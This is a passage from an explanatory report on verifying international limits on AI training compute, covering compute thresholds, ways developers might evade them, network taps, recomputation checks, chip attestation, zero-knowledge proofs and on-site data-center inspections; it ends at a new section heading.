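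The cryptographic fingerprints described earlier are *hashes*. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but different hashes tell a verifier very little about how the models differ. Changing one weight in its last decimal place produces a different hash, even though the model behaves the same. So does removing the model's safeguards, or converting its weights from 16 bits to 4 to make it cheaper to run. Verifiers have to test the model to learn what it can do, and can then use the hash to link the result to a particular file.

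A verifier also can't check a training run by repeating all of it and comparing hashes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that two runs of the same procedure on the same equipment produce different weights, partly because chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and the differences grow over millions of updates. For example, if a chip that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds to 100 each time and ends with 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but still round. Recomputing short stretches of a run reduces this problem, but someone still has to decide how large a difference to accept.

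### The size of a training run

Chips are easier to control because nobody can copy them like a file. Baker and colleagues prefer to count compute rather than electricity, which has many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up very little space. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models that their developer built by further training an existing one, uses the formula from the European Union's AI Act:

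compute = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of peak used

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be a tenth of the ceiling in the earlier example. An H100 has about the same peak speed as an H200 (10¹⁵ operations a second), so at 40 percent use the run would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. At Rahman's figures of $25,000 per chip and about as much again for servers and networking, the equipment would cost around $1.5 billion. It would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as about 30,000 American homes.

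Rahman argues that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data center, because satellite images show the buildings and grid monitoring shows the power use. But the visibility of a run depends on where the limit is:

| Limit (FLOP) | Where it appears | H100s needed for 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | The strictest treaty proposal | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 2,900 | 4 MW |
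| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10²⁷ | The ceiling in the earlier example | 290,000 | 400 MW |

The two laws impose safety or transparency duties above these levels, while the treaty would ban the training. A site with 290 chips needs only about 36 servers and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) criticizes earlier work for not assessing when verification becomes infeasible as violations require less compute.

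Even a verifier who knew the number of chips and the length of the run would be considerably uncertain about how much computation was done, because the share of the chips' capacity in use varies. The developer of the *Thomson* models measured 85 percent use in one stage of training and 56 percent in another. Its total of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP was about 2.2 times the figure it would have got by assuming 30 percent throughout. A cautious verifier could assume 100 percent, but would then estimate 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the 29,000 chips in the example and might accuse a company that had complied. The agreement would also have to specify what counts as an operation, since an H100 can perform twice as many per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit.

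### What weakens a compute limit

A compute limit is useful only while dangerous models need more compute than it allows. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slower rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, or about 3,200 H100s running for 100 days. At the faster rate, it would take about 480 H100s over the same 100 days after one year, and about eight after two. Negotiators can't tell from this range whether a limit would stay useful for years or for months.

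Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett concludes that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require restrictions on research too, which would be hard to verify. Baker and colleagues accept that verification can't enforce a fixed limit indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor frontier AI development while governments prepare defenses against capabilities that will eventually spread.

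Another problem is that the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the training on tasks that follows the main stage. This omission used to matter little. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75 percent of the compute used in the main stage. But it also reports that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

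There are signs that the share of compute spent on reinforcement learning will keep growing. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share rose from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million weights to 28 percent for one with 680 million. Those models are tiny, so the percentages may not apply at the frontier. But 问舟 reports that Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by changing part of the older K3's design and giving it large-scale reinforcement learning. If an agreement limited the compute for each run rather than the total for a model, a developer could keep improving the same model this way.

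*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives an unusually detailed breakdown of what the Chinese company Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning. The company spent $2.6 million on it for its larger model, whose score on a software engineering test rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Only 43.5 percent of the cost went on adjusting the weights. The rest went on inference, with 43.8 percent for generating the model's attempts and 12.7 percent for grading them. A verifier who counted only weight updates would miss this inference, and a company could pass it off as answering customers' questions.

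The same model shows how little compute a large model can need. It has about a trillion weights but uses only 42 billion at each step, and Xiaomi trained it on 30 trillion tokens in the main stage. By the rule of thumb, that stage took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold, though this figure excludes the later stages.

A developer can also train a small model on a stronger model's answers, a method called *distillation*. Xiaomi used it to make a model with nine billion weights. Training such a model on ten billion tokens of answers would take about 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in 16 days. The small model would usually be less capable than the large one, and somebody has to build the large one first. Distillation is therefore more useful for catching up than for advancing the frontier, but a government would worry about a rival catching up during a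 pause.

*Beyond Training* (2026) lists other ways to reach frontier capability below a training threshold, including fine-tuning an existing model, reusing its parts and expanding it. The *Thomson* models show how the accounting can go wrong. Their developer reported 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the European threshold, but that figure covers only the further training and leaves out the compute used to make the original model.

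Developers can also spread training over several sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites combine their changes, so they exchange much less data than chips in one building normally do. The largest published run using one family of these methods trained a model with 72 billion weights and used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/200 of 10²⁶. Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined developer could exceed existing and proposed limits this way, though less and less efficiently. The simulations extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, so they are more convincing for the lower limits than for 10²⁶ and above.

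Since the same chips do both training and inference, a company with a very large data center can plausibly claim that it is for inference. Rahman notes that the compute used to run a model over its lifetime is generally within a factor of ten of the compute used to train it. Scher and Thiergart think training would be hard to identify from outside signs such as power consumption if a government were trying to disguise it.

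Inference can also be risky in itself, since a model that works on a problem for longer can often do more. *Beyond Training* finds that existing compute thresholds don't address this risk. Barnett notes that the gap may be manageable if reaching a dangerous level takes a large cluster, because inspectors would already be monitoring it.

### Four questions for a verifier

Baker and colleagues provide a useful way to organize these difficulties. In their framework, companies confidentially declare which chips they have and what they use them for. The verifier then has to answer four questions:

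- **Are the declared uses reported correctly?** A company might declare one training run and carry out another.
- **Do the declared uses comply with the rules?** A company might honestly report a run that was too large, or a model that had skipped a required test.
- **Do known data centers have undeclared uses?** Some of the chips might be working on a secret project.
- **Are there hidden data centers?** This includes scattered collections of chips that could together carry out a large violation.

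If the verifier can rule out a violation under all four, no large-scale violation remains. Engineers have begun to design equipment around these questions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes a network tap to help answer the first and third. Each of the difficulties above makes some of the questions harder:

| Difficulty | Questions it affects | Reason |
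|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs produce different weights | Correct reporting | A mismatch does not prove that the company lied |
| A hash does not reveal capability | Compliance | The verifier still has to test the model |
| Better algorithms and distillation | Compliance; hidden data centers | A dangerous model may be under the limit, and a smaller site can produce it |
| Reinforcement learning | Correct reporting; undeclared use | Much of the work resembles ordinary inference |
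| Training spread over several sites | Undeclared use; hidden data centers | Each site does only part of the run |
| Shared hardware for training and inference | Correct reporting; undeclared use | A company can present training as customer service |

Ruling out undeclared use takes as much precision as ruling out a secret cluster. If a country has declared two million H100-class chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than 1.5 percent of the chips' time over 100 days, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP less than 0.15 percent. An estimate based on chip counts and typical rates of use would be far too rough to reveal either run.

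The verifier also has to do well on every question, because a cheater can choose the violation least likely to be detected. If the chance of detection is 90 percent for the first three kinds of violation but 30 percent for a hidden data center, a rational cheater will build the data center. A 30 percent chance is well below the 67 percent needed to deter cheating in the earlier example. A cheater could also split a violation, for instance between undeclared work at a known site and a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a margin for this, such as investigating each part once it reaches half the size that would count as a violation overall.

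The framework applies to thousands of chips running for months, so it doesn't cover a secret copy of a model running on 16 chips. Running millions of copies would still require a large data center, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even in small-scale use. They also treat the choice of rules as a separate problem. Even if a verifier proved that every company had stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, one of them could still have built a dangerous model.

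Harack and colleagues are nevertheless fairly optimistic, even though they deliberately assume that training over many sites works with little loss and that algorithms may improve quickly. They think rules on computation in data centers can't be verified today, but expect that they could be after five years of serious effort. Under their assumptions, verification would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones, and governments would have to install special equipment in them. Baker and colleagues also think the technical problems can be solved, but warn that a cheater could probably get around the equipment until researchers make substantial progress.

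## Checking declared computation inside a data center

Much of the equipment needed for verification would sit inside declared data centers and show whether the chips there did what their owner reported. Suppose a Chinese company declares that a site only answers customers' questions with one approved model. The US government wants to check this, but the company won't show it the model, the questions or the answers.

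The most complete design for this problem comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Naci Cankaya presents it as a working draft in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* and invites readers to find its mistakes. The design relies on network taps like the one in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by a team based partly at Oxford. Cankaya is the lead author of that paper too, so neither paper is independent confirmation of the other.

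### From the cable to the verdict

A customer's question reaches the chips through an optical cable, and the answer goes back the same way. A network tap on the cable copies all the traffic, cuts the copy into pieces without interpreting them, and computes a hash of each piece. The verifier receives only the hashes and can't read the traffic from them. But the company can't change its account of the traffic later, because different traffic would produce different hashes. The company stores the traffic itself and keeps a list of what each group of hashes represents, such as a file download or the answer to a particular request.

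Perhaps months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to an isolated room in the same building. The company must supply the matching traffic and the settings it used. Computers in the room check the traffic against the hashes, put the same question to the same model, and compare the result with the answer that went through the cable. They can also check whether the model was on an approved list and whether the customer was using it for something the agreement forbids. If the checks pass, only a short confirmation leaves the room. Otherwise the message lists the suspicious hashes, and the data behind them stays inside.

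A company that can't produce the traffic has failed the check. A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, since the cause could be a false declaration, a software error or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Cankaya points out that a cheater could blame an innocent fault, so the two governments would have to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

The taps are meant to make secret computation useless, not to prevent it, because the results would have to leave through a cable where the company must account for the traffic. The Oxford device also overwrites the arbitrary numbers and irregular timing in ordinary network traffic, which could otherwise carry hidden messages. These measures fail if data can leave by another route, so the design also needs guards, sensors and inspections of the cabling.

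This arrangement suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can run inference on their own, and mostly text and files cross the boundary around them. In a large training run, the chips exchange enormous amounts of data with each other, so the boundary might have to enclose the whole cluster. Otherwise, taps would have to sample the much faster links inside the cluster, and engineers don't yet know whether simple taps work there under realistic conditions.

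### Hardware that neither side has to take on trust

A tap made by China could send false hashes, and one made by the United States could smuggle out the company's secrets. One solution would be a chip that both governments had examined and trusted, but Cankaya thinks researchers should largely give up on this. Someone could sabotage a chip during manufacture by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any parts, and the change is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for nuclear inspections, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

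The MIRI design lets each side use its own processors and watch what the other side's processors send. The verifier supplies the tap, and a splitter sends the same light from the tap to both the verifier and the company. The company knows what traffic went through the cable, so it can compute the hashes the tap should have sent and confirm that it sent nothing else. The simplest splitter is two fused glass fibers, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

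A dishonest tap might still hide information in the timing or color of the light. To prevent this, the company's equipment receives and retransmits the signal, and another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the company didn't alter the hashes. When the Oxford device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines them so that neither side controls the result.

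The isolated room contains at least three computers, supplied by the company, the verifier and a third party. They do the same work, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. An attacker would have to corrupt all three in the same way to change the verdict secretly. Rerunning a large model also takes fast AI chips that nobody can fully check, so a small, simple computer supervises each chip. It gives the chip the question and compares the chip's answer with the one the company claims to have produced. The chip never receives the company's answer, so it can't fake a match even if it has been sabotaged.

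This convincingly avoids the problem of trust, but it adds a good deal of equipment, and each piece needs installing, powering and guarding. The room is also a risk because it would hold model weights and customer data next to a computer that the verifier controls. Cankaya accepts that even a leak of a few bits could matter.

### How many checks are enough

Rerunning everything would take about as many chips as the original work, so the verifier relies on random samples. If a fraction f of the records is false, one random check misses with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

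1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 0.001 and n = 3,000, the chance of missing every false record is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, just under 5 percent, so the verifier finds at least one about 95 percent of the time.

| Random checks | 1% of records false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

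Three thousand checks are almost as informative about a trillion records as about a million, which keeps the amount of checking manageable. The verifier needs to catch only one false record to detect cheating.

In the earlier example of a country with two million declared chips, a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP used less than 1.5 percent of the chips' time, and one of 10²⁵ FLOP less than 0.15 percent. If false records made up the same share of all records, about 200 random checks would give a 95 percent chance of finding the larger run, and about 2,000 would give the same chance of finding the smaller one.

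These figures assume that a rerun always exposes a false record, but the reliability of the rerun matters as much as the number of checks. If it exposed a false record only half the time, 3,000 checks would find a 0.1 percent violation with probability 78 percent instead of 95. By the same formula, if a fault makes one honest record in a thousand fail, 3,000 checks will produce at least one false alarm 95 percent of the time.

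### When the rerun does not match

Rounding differences affect inference as well as training, because the order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on how many requests it is processing together, and that number changes from moment to moment. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model was given the same question 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

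Their method, published in November 2025, tests whether rounding could plausibly explain the differences. For each token a model writes, it gives every possible token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the verifier uses the same seed as the company, it gets the same random numbers, so an honest rerun differs only through rounding. In the experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates.

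For each token, the verifier calculates

gap = total for the token the verifier would pick − total for the token the company reported.

Suppose the verifier's totals are 8.31 for "river", 8.30 for "stream" and 6.90 for "bank". If the company reported "river", the gap is zero. If it reported "stream", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily cause. If it reported "bank", the gap is 1.41, which rounding is unlikely to cause. A single token is weak evidence, so the verifier combines the gaps over hundreds of tokens and compares the result with a limit set from honest runs.

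Karvonen and colleagues tested this method on models whose weights they had secretly compressed to 4 bits, as a company might do to free some of its chips for undeclared work. Within 300 tokens of output, a few paragraphs, the method scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of honest from compressed models and 0.5 means guessing. A variant that compares a summary of the model's internal values reached the same score with two tokens, but it shows only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it. Checking an answer is also often three to five times as fast as generating it, because the verifier can feed in the whole answer at once.

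The method worked less well when the honest runs came from different types of chip. With one Qwen model running on both A100 and H200 chips, it still caught large changes but had trouble detecting a slight increase in the randomness setting. Any tolerance for rounding also leaves a cheater a little room to hide something.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that the tolerance may be unnecessary. In Cankaya's experiments, repeated runs matched to the last bit when they used the same type of chip, software versions, weight format, division of work among chips and number of requests handled together. Of these, only the number of requests changes during normal operation, and it can be recorded as one whole number per step. The only real randomness came from an older piece of software for certain compressed models. Cankaya also wrote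 a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicted the exact results of several Nvidia chips.

If this works for frontier models, a verifier could treat any mismatch as a fault or a false declaration. But the program mostly reproduced separate parts of a model with four billion weights, and Cankaya did not design it for speed. Karvonen and colleagues expected statistical tests to remain necessary because companies use their own software and a mix of chips. However, an agreement could require companies to record the missing details at very little cost to them.

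### Checking a training run

A verifier can check each answer to a customer separately, but each step of training starts from weights that all the earlier steps produced. To check training, the verifier therefore needs to know the model's state at many points during the run, and saving a full copy each time would take a lot of storage.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records a small summary of the weights before and after every update, together with a hash of the data, and links each record to the previous one. The software then reruns 1 percent of the updates, chosen at random. Liu and Sharma show mathematically that a false change to the weights will either alter the summary or affect so many weights that a rerun is likely to expose it. If a developer falsified 300 updates, the sampling formula gives a 95 percent chance that at least one of them would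 be rerun.

The method worked on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. It detected nearly all tampering with the training data that was extensive enough to do meaningful harm, and in theory an honest run always passes. In the main tests, it added at most 19 percent to training time and 11 percent to memory use.

The weak point of Liu and Sharma's system for an international agreement is that its signing program runs on the developer's own machine. They disguise the program's code and assume that the developer can't forge or modify it. That may be enough to stop a researcher from cheating on a public leaderboard, as they intended, but it would be a poor defense against a government. Taps outside the developer's control would provide better evidence.

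In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) present a check for customers who hire another company to adapt a model. It compares gradients, the numbers the training software uses to update each weight. They first run the same training honestly on different types of chip to measure how much the gradients normally vary. A verifier then reruns random parts of the real training and rejects any larger difference. The ten types of chip in their tests included one from AMD, so the method doesn't depend on everyone using Nvidia hardware.

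The strict version of this limit rejected less than 0.5 percent of honest steps. At the worst measured rate, 3,000 checks would produce about 13 false alarms. A limit three times looser rejected no honest work in the main attack tests and still caught every attack. When a looser limit was reused on a different dataset, false rejections rose to as much as 1.1 percent. In the most demanding test, an attacker who knew the rules tried to push a model toward chosen wrong answers. The attacker changed 86 percent of the targeted answers when nobody checked, and none when required to stay within the limit.

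| | *Training Witnesses* | *OVIG* |
|---|---|---|
| Largest language model tested | 2 billion weights | 4 billion weights, with only some of them trained |
| Added cost | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 14.3% more computation |
| Honest work rejected | None in theory | Under 0.5% of steps with the strict limit; up to 1.1% when reusing a looser limit |
| Tampering missed | Almost none at harmful levels | None in the attacks tested |
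| What the parties must trust | A signing program on the developer's machine | A majority of the reviewing committee |

A committee with an honest majority is hard to form from two rivals, and *OVIG* doesn't keep the training data private during a dispute. Running the check inside MIRI's isolated room might solve both problems, although nobody has tried it.

Looking for suspicious patterns in a training log would take less computation than rerunning the training. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *SciCheck* on tiny models of up to 500,000 weights. When they faked a run by copying statistics from a genuine one, none of their statistical detectors could distinguish it from honest training, and only a rerun exposed it. Checking logs alone is therefore an unreliable way to catch a determined cheater.

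No one knows how well these methods work at the frontier. The *Training Witnesses* tests used two chips at a time and left out reinforcement learning. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 1,400 times as many weights as the largest model tested.

### Chips that report on themselves

The taps would matter less if AI chips could report reliably on their own use. Nvidia's H100 already has some of the necessary features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a secret key fused into the chip at manufacture, a startup process that checks the signature on the chip's basic software, and *attestation*, which sends a remote computer signed evidence of the result. Attestation is usually used with a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer that hides code and data even from the machine's operator.

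The same tools can support recomputation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which customers of an AI company rerun parts of training or inference inside an enclave and compare the results, allowing for rounding. *Beyond Training* estimates that providers could comply within two to three years if a regulator required attestation for inference. The hardware is already in commercial use, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such service for their models.

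Attestation shifts trust to whoever designed the chip and manages its keys. If a Chinese data center used Nvidia chips, the Chinese government would have to worry that the company had built in a backdoor for American intelligence. The US government would have to worry that Chinese engineers, who could take the chips apart, had extracted the keys and could forge attestations. If the data center used Chinese chips, the US government would have to rely on a Chinese manufacturer's signature. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of verification researchers, adds that current attestation systems offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and generally don't suit the largest models.

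New chips designed for verification might reduce these fears. But Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimate that developing, certifying and installing them would take six to ten years. For now, attestation is more useful between a company and its customers, or as an extra check that a cheater would have to defeat along with the taps.

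### Proofs and memory wipes

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical way to show that a computation produced a certain result without revealing its private inputs. It would remove the need for the isolated room, because no computer belonging to the verifier would handle the company's secrets. Cankaya regards such proofs as a second option that could replace the room if they become practical.

The main drawback of these proofs is how long they take to compute. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite an extrapolation in which a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove, because the model makes a new pass for every token. Cankaya instead assumes that the proof needs to cover only one pass over the finished text. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) supports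 Cankaya's assumption, as it describes recent systems that prove a whole answer at once.

Proving only a sample of requests greatly reduces the computation needed. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of that day's requests were falsely declared. For a model 100 times larger, each proof would take about ten times as much computation. Existing systems are also flawed for this purpose because they prove a whole-number approximation of the calculation, not the exact arithmetic the chip performed.

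Training is much harder to prove. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that existing methods would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Their own proposal, from June 2026, would prove only random samples of the work and use network taps as an independent record. They expect it to add roughly 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training and think a deployable prototype would take about three years. They have not yet measured the full system's performance, and the figures cover only the main stage of training for models that use all their weights at every step. The design would not cover Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, for example, but they think they can extend the method to such models and to reinforcement learning.

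A verifier can wipe a machine's memory without examining its computation, by filling the memory with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine returns them correctly and fast enough, it has no room left for a secret, half-trained model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping memory every few minutes, so that newly trained weights disappear before the developer can finish copying them to other servers. The author guesses that developers would need at least a year to invent training methods that work around this, if they could do it at all.

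However, Cankaya estimates that wiping a group of servers takes tens of minutes for their working memory and hours for their storage drives, so wiping them every few minutes would leave no time for work. Less frequent wipes could help confirm that a cluster was empty when a monitoring period began, and engineers have started early experiments. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes another way to rule out training, which is to test for a property that inference workloads naturally have and frontier training necessarily lacks. A company could then keep serving customers without revealing confidential information.

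### What engineers have built so far

Two companies are turning parts of these designs into working systems. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is also working on tap design, power measurement and memory wipes. The pilot is the closest thing to a test of the MIRI design, although one rack can't reproduce the network of a frontier data center.

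Amodo also grades progress across the field, and Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarizes the grades. Recomputation algorithms have made significant progress, but four other areas are not on track: securing the computers that do the reruns, reporting the results, making sure that taps are correctly installed, and physical security and audits. Work on attacking a recomputation system to find its weaknesses has not started. The lagging areas need buildings, special hardware and skilled attackers, while a few researchers with rented chips can do most of the work that has progressed.

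Lucid, a startup, plans to test its system for checking claims about where chips are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded. The testbed will equip two servers, with 16 H100 chips between them, inside a working research cluster. This will be a much better test than a company's own demonstration because a government-funded institute will attack the system, following a plan that Lucid doesn't see in advance, and the results will be published even if they are embarrassing.

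Unlike MIRI's design, the first version relies partly on secure enclaves and never keeps a full copy of the traffic, although Lucid also plans to prototype recomputation. One of its targets is to estimate computation from power use to within 10 percent. That could expose a badly false declaration, but not a secret run that takes 1.5 percent of the chips' time.

*AViD Workshop 2026* describes a May 2026 meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed the same technologies. They paid particular attention to proving which version of a model is running, because current methods can probably do this and companies have their own reasons to want it, such as protection against tampering by employees. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype. Participants treated proof about training, including how much computation a run used, more as a subject for future research. Many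 of the approaches were not yet ready for use at scale.

Funding a first device is unlikely to be the main obstacle. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that developing a demonstration tap would cost roughly as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, but nobody has built one large enough to test whether this is possible. Lucid Computing says its own system will not be good enough for a treaty. Nobody has yet solved how to expand from two servers to 100,000 chips, and the hardest part is the number of devices that someone would have to install correctly and protect from tampering.

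## Inspecting data centers and finding hidden ones

A network tap only records traffic from the chips it is connected to. A company could pass every check on its declared traffic while running a second cluster in a locked room or in another province. Inspectors therefore have to visit the declared buildings, and somebody has to search for undeclared ones.

### One visit, from notice to report

No government has inspected another's data centers under an AI agreement, because no such agreement exists. But researchers have proposed most of the steps of such an inspection, and arms control inspectors have practiced many of them. Suppose a Chinese company declares a site with 100,000 H200-class chips, and the United States sends inspectors. Chinese inspectors would have the same rights at American sites.

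An inspection starts from what the operator has declared. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry in which each operator lists its AI chips and their locations, and updates the list whenever it sells or moves any. Inspectors would also want floor plans, the capacity of the power supply and a diagram showing every cable that leaves the building.

They might then give 24 hours' notice, as nuclear inspectors do under the Additional Protocol. The company needs time to arrange escorts and cover its secrets. A day is probably too short to empty a hall of 12,500 servers unnoticed, but long enough for smaller deceptions. In testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen cited a press investigation into smugglers who learned that an inspection was coming, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China, and attached them to other machines.

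A team of about a dozen might include electrical and network engineers, chip specialists and interpreters. They would first compare the building with its plans, measuring rooms and following cables to find spaces missing from the drawings. Harack and colleagues think a company has plenty of ways to prove that a site contains the declared hardware and nothing else. Inspectors can also check the declared number of chips against the power supply. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts. If the transformers could deliver 300 megawatts, the company would have to explain what the rest was for.

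Counting servers is quick, but confirming that each one contains working chips of the declared type takes longer, so inspectors would open a random sample. If the company had moved 1,000 chips, 1 percent of its declared total, to a secret site and left dummies in their place, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one dummy. Because labels are easy to copy, inspectors could also have each sampled chip sign a random number with its built-in secret key. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect these keys well enough against a state.

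Seals and cameras keep the count valid after the team leaves. Seals show whether anyone has opened a server, while cameras and other sensors cover the aisles and doors. Repairs complicate this. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, during which there were 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 47 a day. Many would not require anyone to open a server, but some would, and Harack and colleagues note that each such repair creates a risk unless an inspector oversees it. A large site might therefore need resident inspectors, as the missile plant at Votkinsk did.

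The team would also test the monitoring equipment. It could compare the sealed electricity meter with a portable one, examine the network taps and look for cables that bypass them.

The inspectors' report would list what they counted, what they could not see and any discrepancies. Suppose 40 chips are missing and the company says they are at a repair shop. The company might get ten days to produce them before the dispute goes to a joint commission, like the one under the INF Treaty.

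The agreement also has to say what happens while a dispute is unresolved. At Votkinsk, three railcars departed without being scanned while the two sides argued. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the strictest treaty proposal, would require operators to switch off chips whose use nobody can adequately verify. Inspectors, or another approved method, would then confirm that the chips stayed off. The operator would lose money during any delay, which gives it a reason to cooperate. But a hostile verifier could shut down a rival's data center by raising doubts, so both governments would want limits on the rule.

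### What the company may cover

*Managed access* lets inspectors answer an agreed question while unrelated secrets stay covered, as with the warheads at Russian missile bases. A data center contains more secrets that need protecting than a missile base does. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy research institute IAPS, describes attackers who infer encryption keys from a chip's electrical emissions, tamper with cables or cooling equipment, or copy the model weights. An inspector who brought instruments close to the servers could attempt the first two.

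| What the company could cover | What inspectors would still need |
|---|---|
| Model weights and customers' data | No direct view, as long as taps and reruns can check them |
| Chip layouts and wiring inside a cluster | The number and type of chips, and every cable that crosses the cluster's boundary |
| Moment-to-moment power use | Total energy use over an hour or a day |
| Alarms, guard schedules and other security systems | Evidence that nobody can move chips in or out without passing the agreed cameras |

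The agreement would have to specify how often power meters report. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a running model, even when the chip's own security features protect it. Totals over longer periods don't carry the same danger, and a verifier can still use them to estimate how much computation took place. Inspectors could also bring two identical sets of instruments and let the hosts choose one to keep and take apart.

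For more sensitive sites, the strictest treaty proposal allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. For military AI, Harack and colleagues suggest putting chips in a standard shipping container. Both governments would inspect the container at a shared facility and fit it with sensors, and the military could then take it anywhere. The sensors would keep reporting whether anyone had opened the container, without revealing its location.

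Even this could reveal the container's location. A rival might set off small earthquakes or electromagnetic pulses from several places and work out the location from the time each one appeared in the sensor readings. Shielding and less precise sensors would help, but Harack and colleagues call the whole idea highly speculative.

### The jointly verified data center

Some questions, such as whether a company trained a model on forbidden data, can be answered only by examining the secret material. Under the MIRI design, this would happen in an isolated room at the company's site. Harack and colleagues, the first two of whom work at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, instead propose a separate data center, preferably in a country not closely aligned with either side. Both governments would inspect and monitor it, and in normal operation nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed.

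The company's data center would first produce hashes of its work. Later, the company would send the encrypted data behind those hashes to the neutral site, and the verifier would send its secret tests. Computers at the site would confirm that the data matched the hashes, run the tests, release only the result and erase the data. Each government might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers if someone attacked the site.

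If the automated result were unclear, a human assessor could look at the data. Because nobody can erase a person's memory, the assessor would send out only one bit per question, "compliant" or "not compliant", and might afterward be barred from working for any government or major AI company for some years, or even have to live in isolation. Harack and colleagues consider the extreme version unworkable in most cases, which seems right.

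A neutral site could discourage cheating in a way that a room at the company's site could not. If both countries also moved some of their ordinary AI computing there, a government that left the agreement would lose access to those chips without anyone having to impose a penalty.

But the company would have to send its model weights abroad, and the host country could seize the building. No publicly known method would secure such a facility well enough, either. Harack and colleagues say that no civilian AI data center is believed to be able to withstand serious attacks by a state with strong cyber capabilities. Disconnecting the site from outside networks would help, but it would make remote monitoring difficult for the two governments. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but they consider the site's feasibility a major open question. The isolated room looks like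 the easier first step, because the weights would stay in the country.

### How small a hidden site could be

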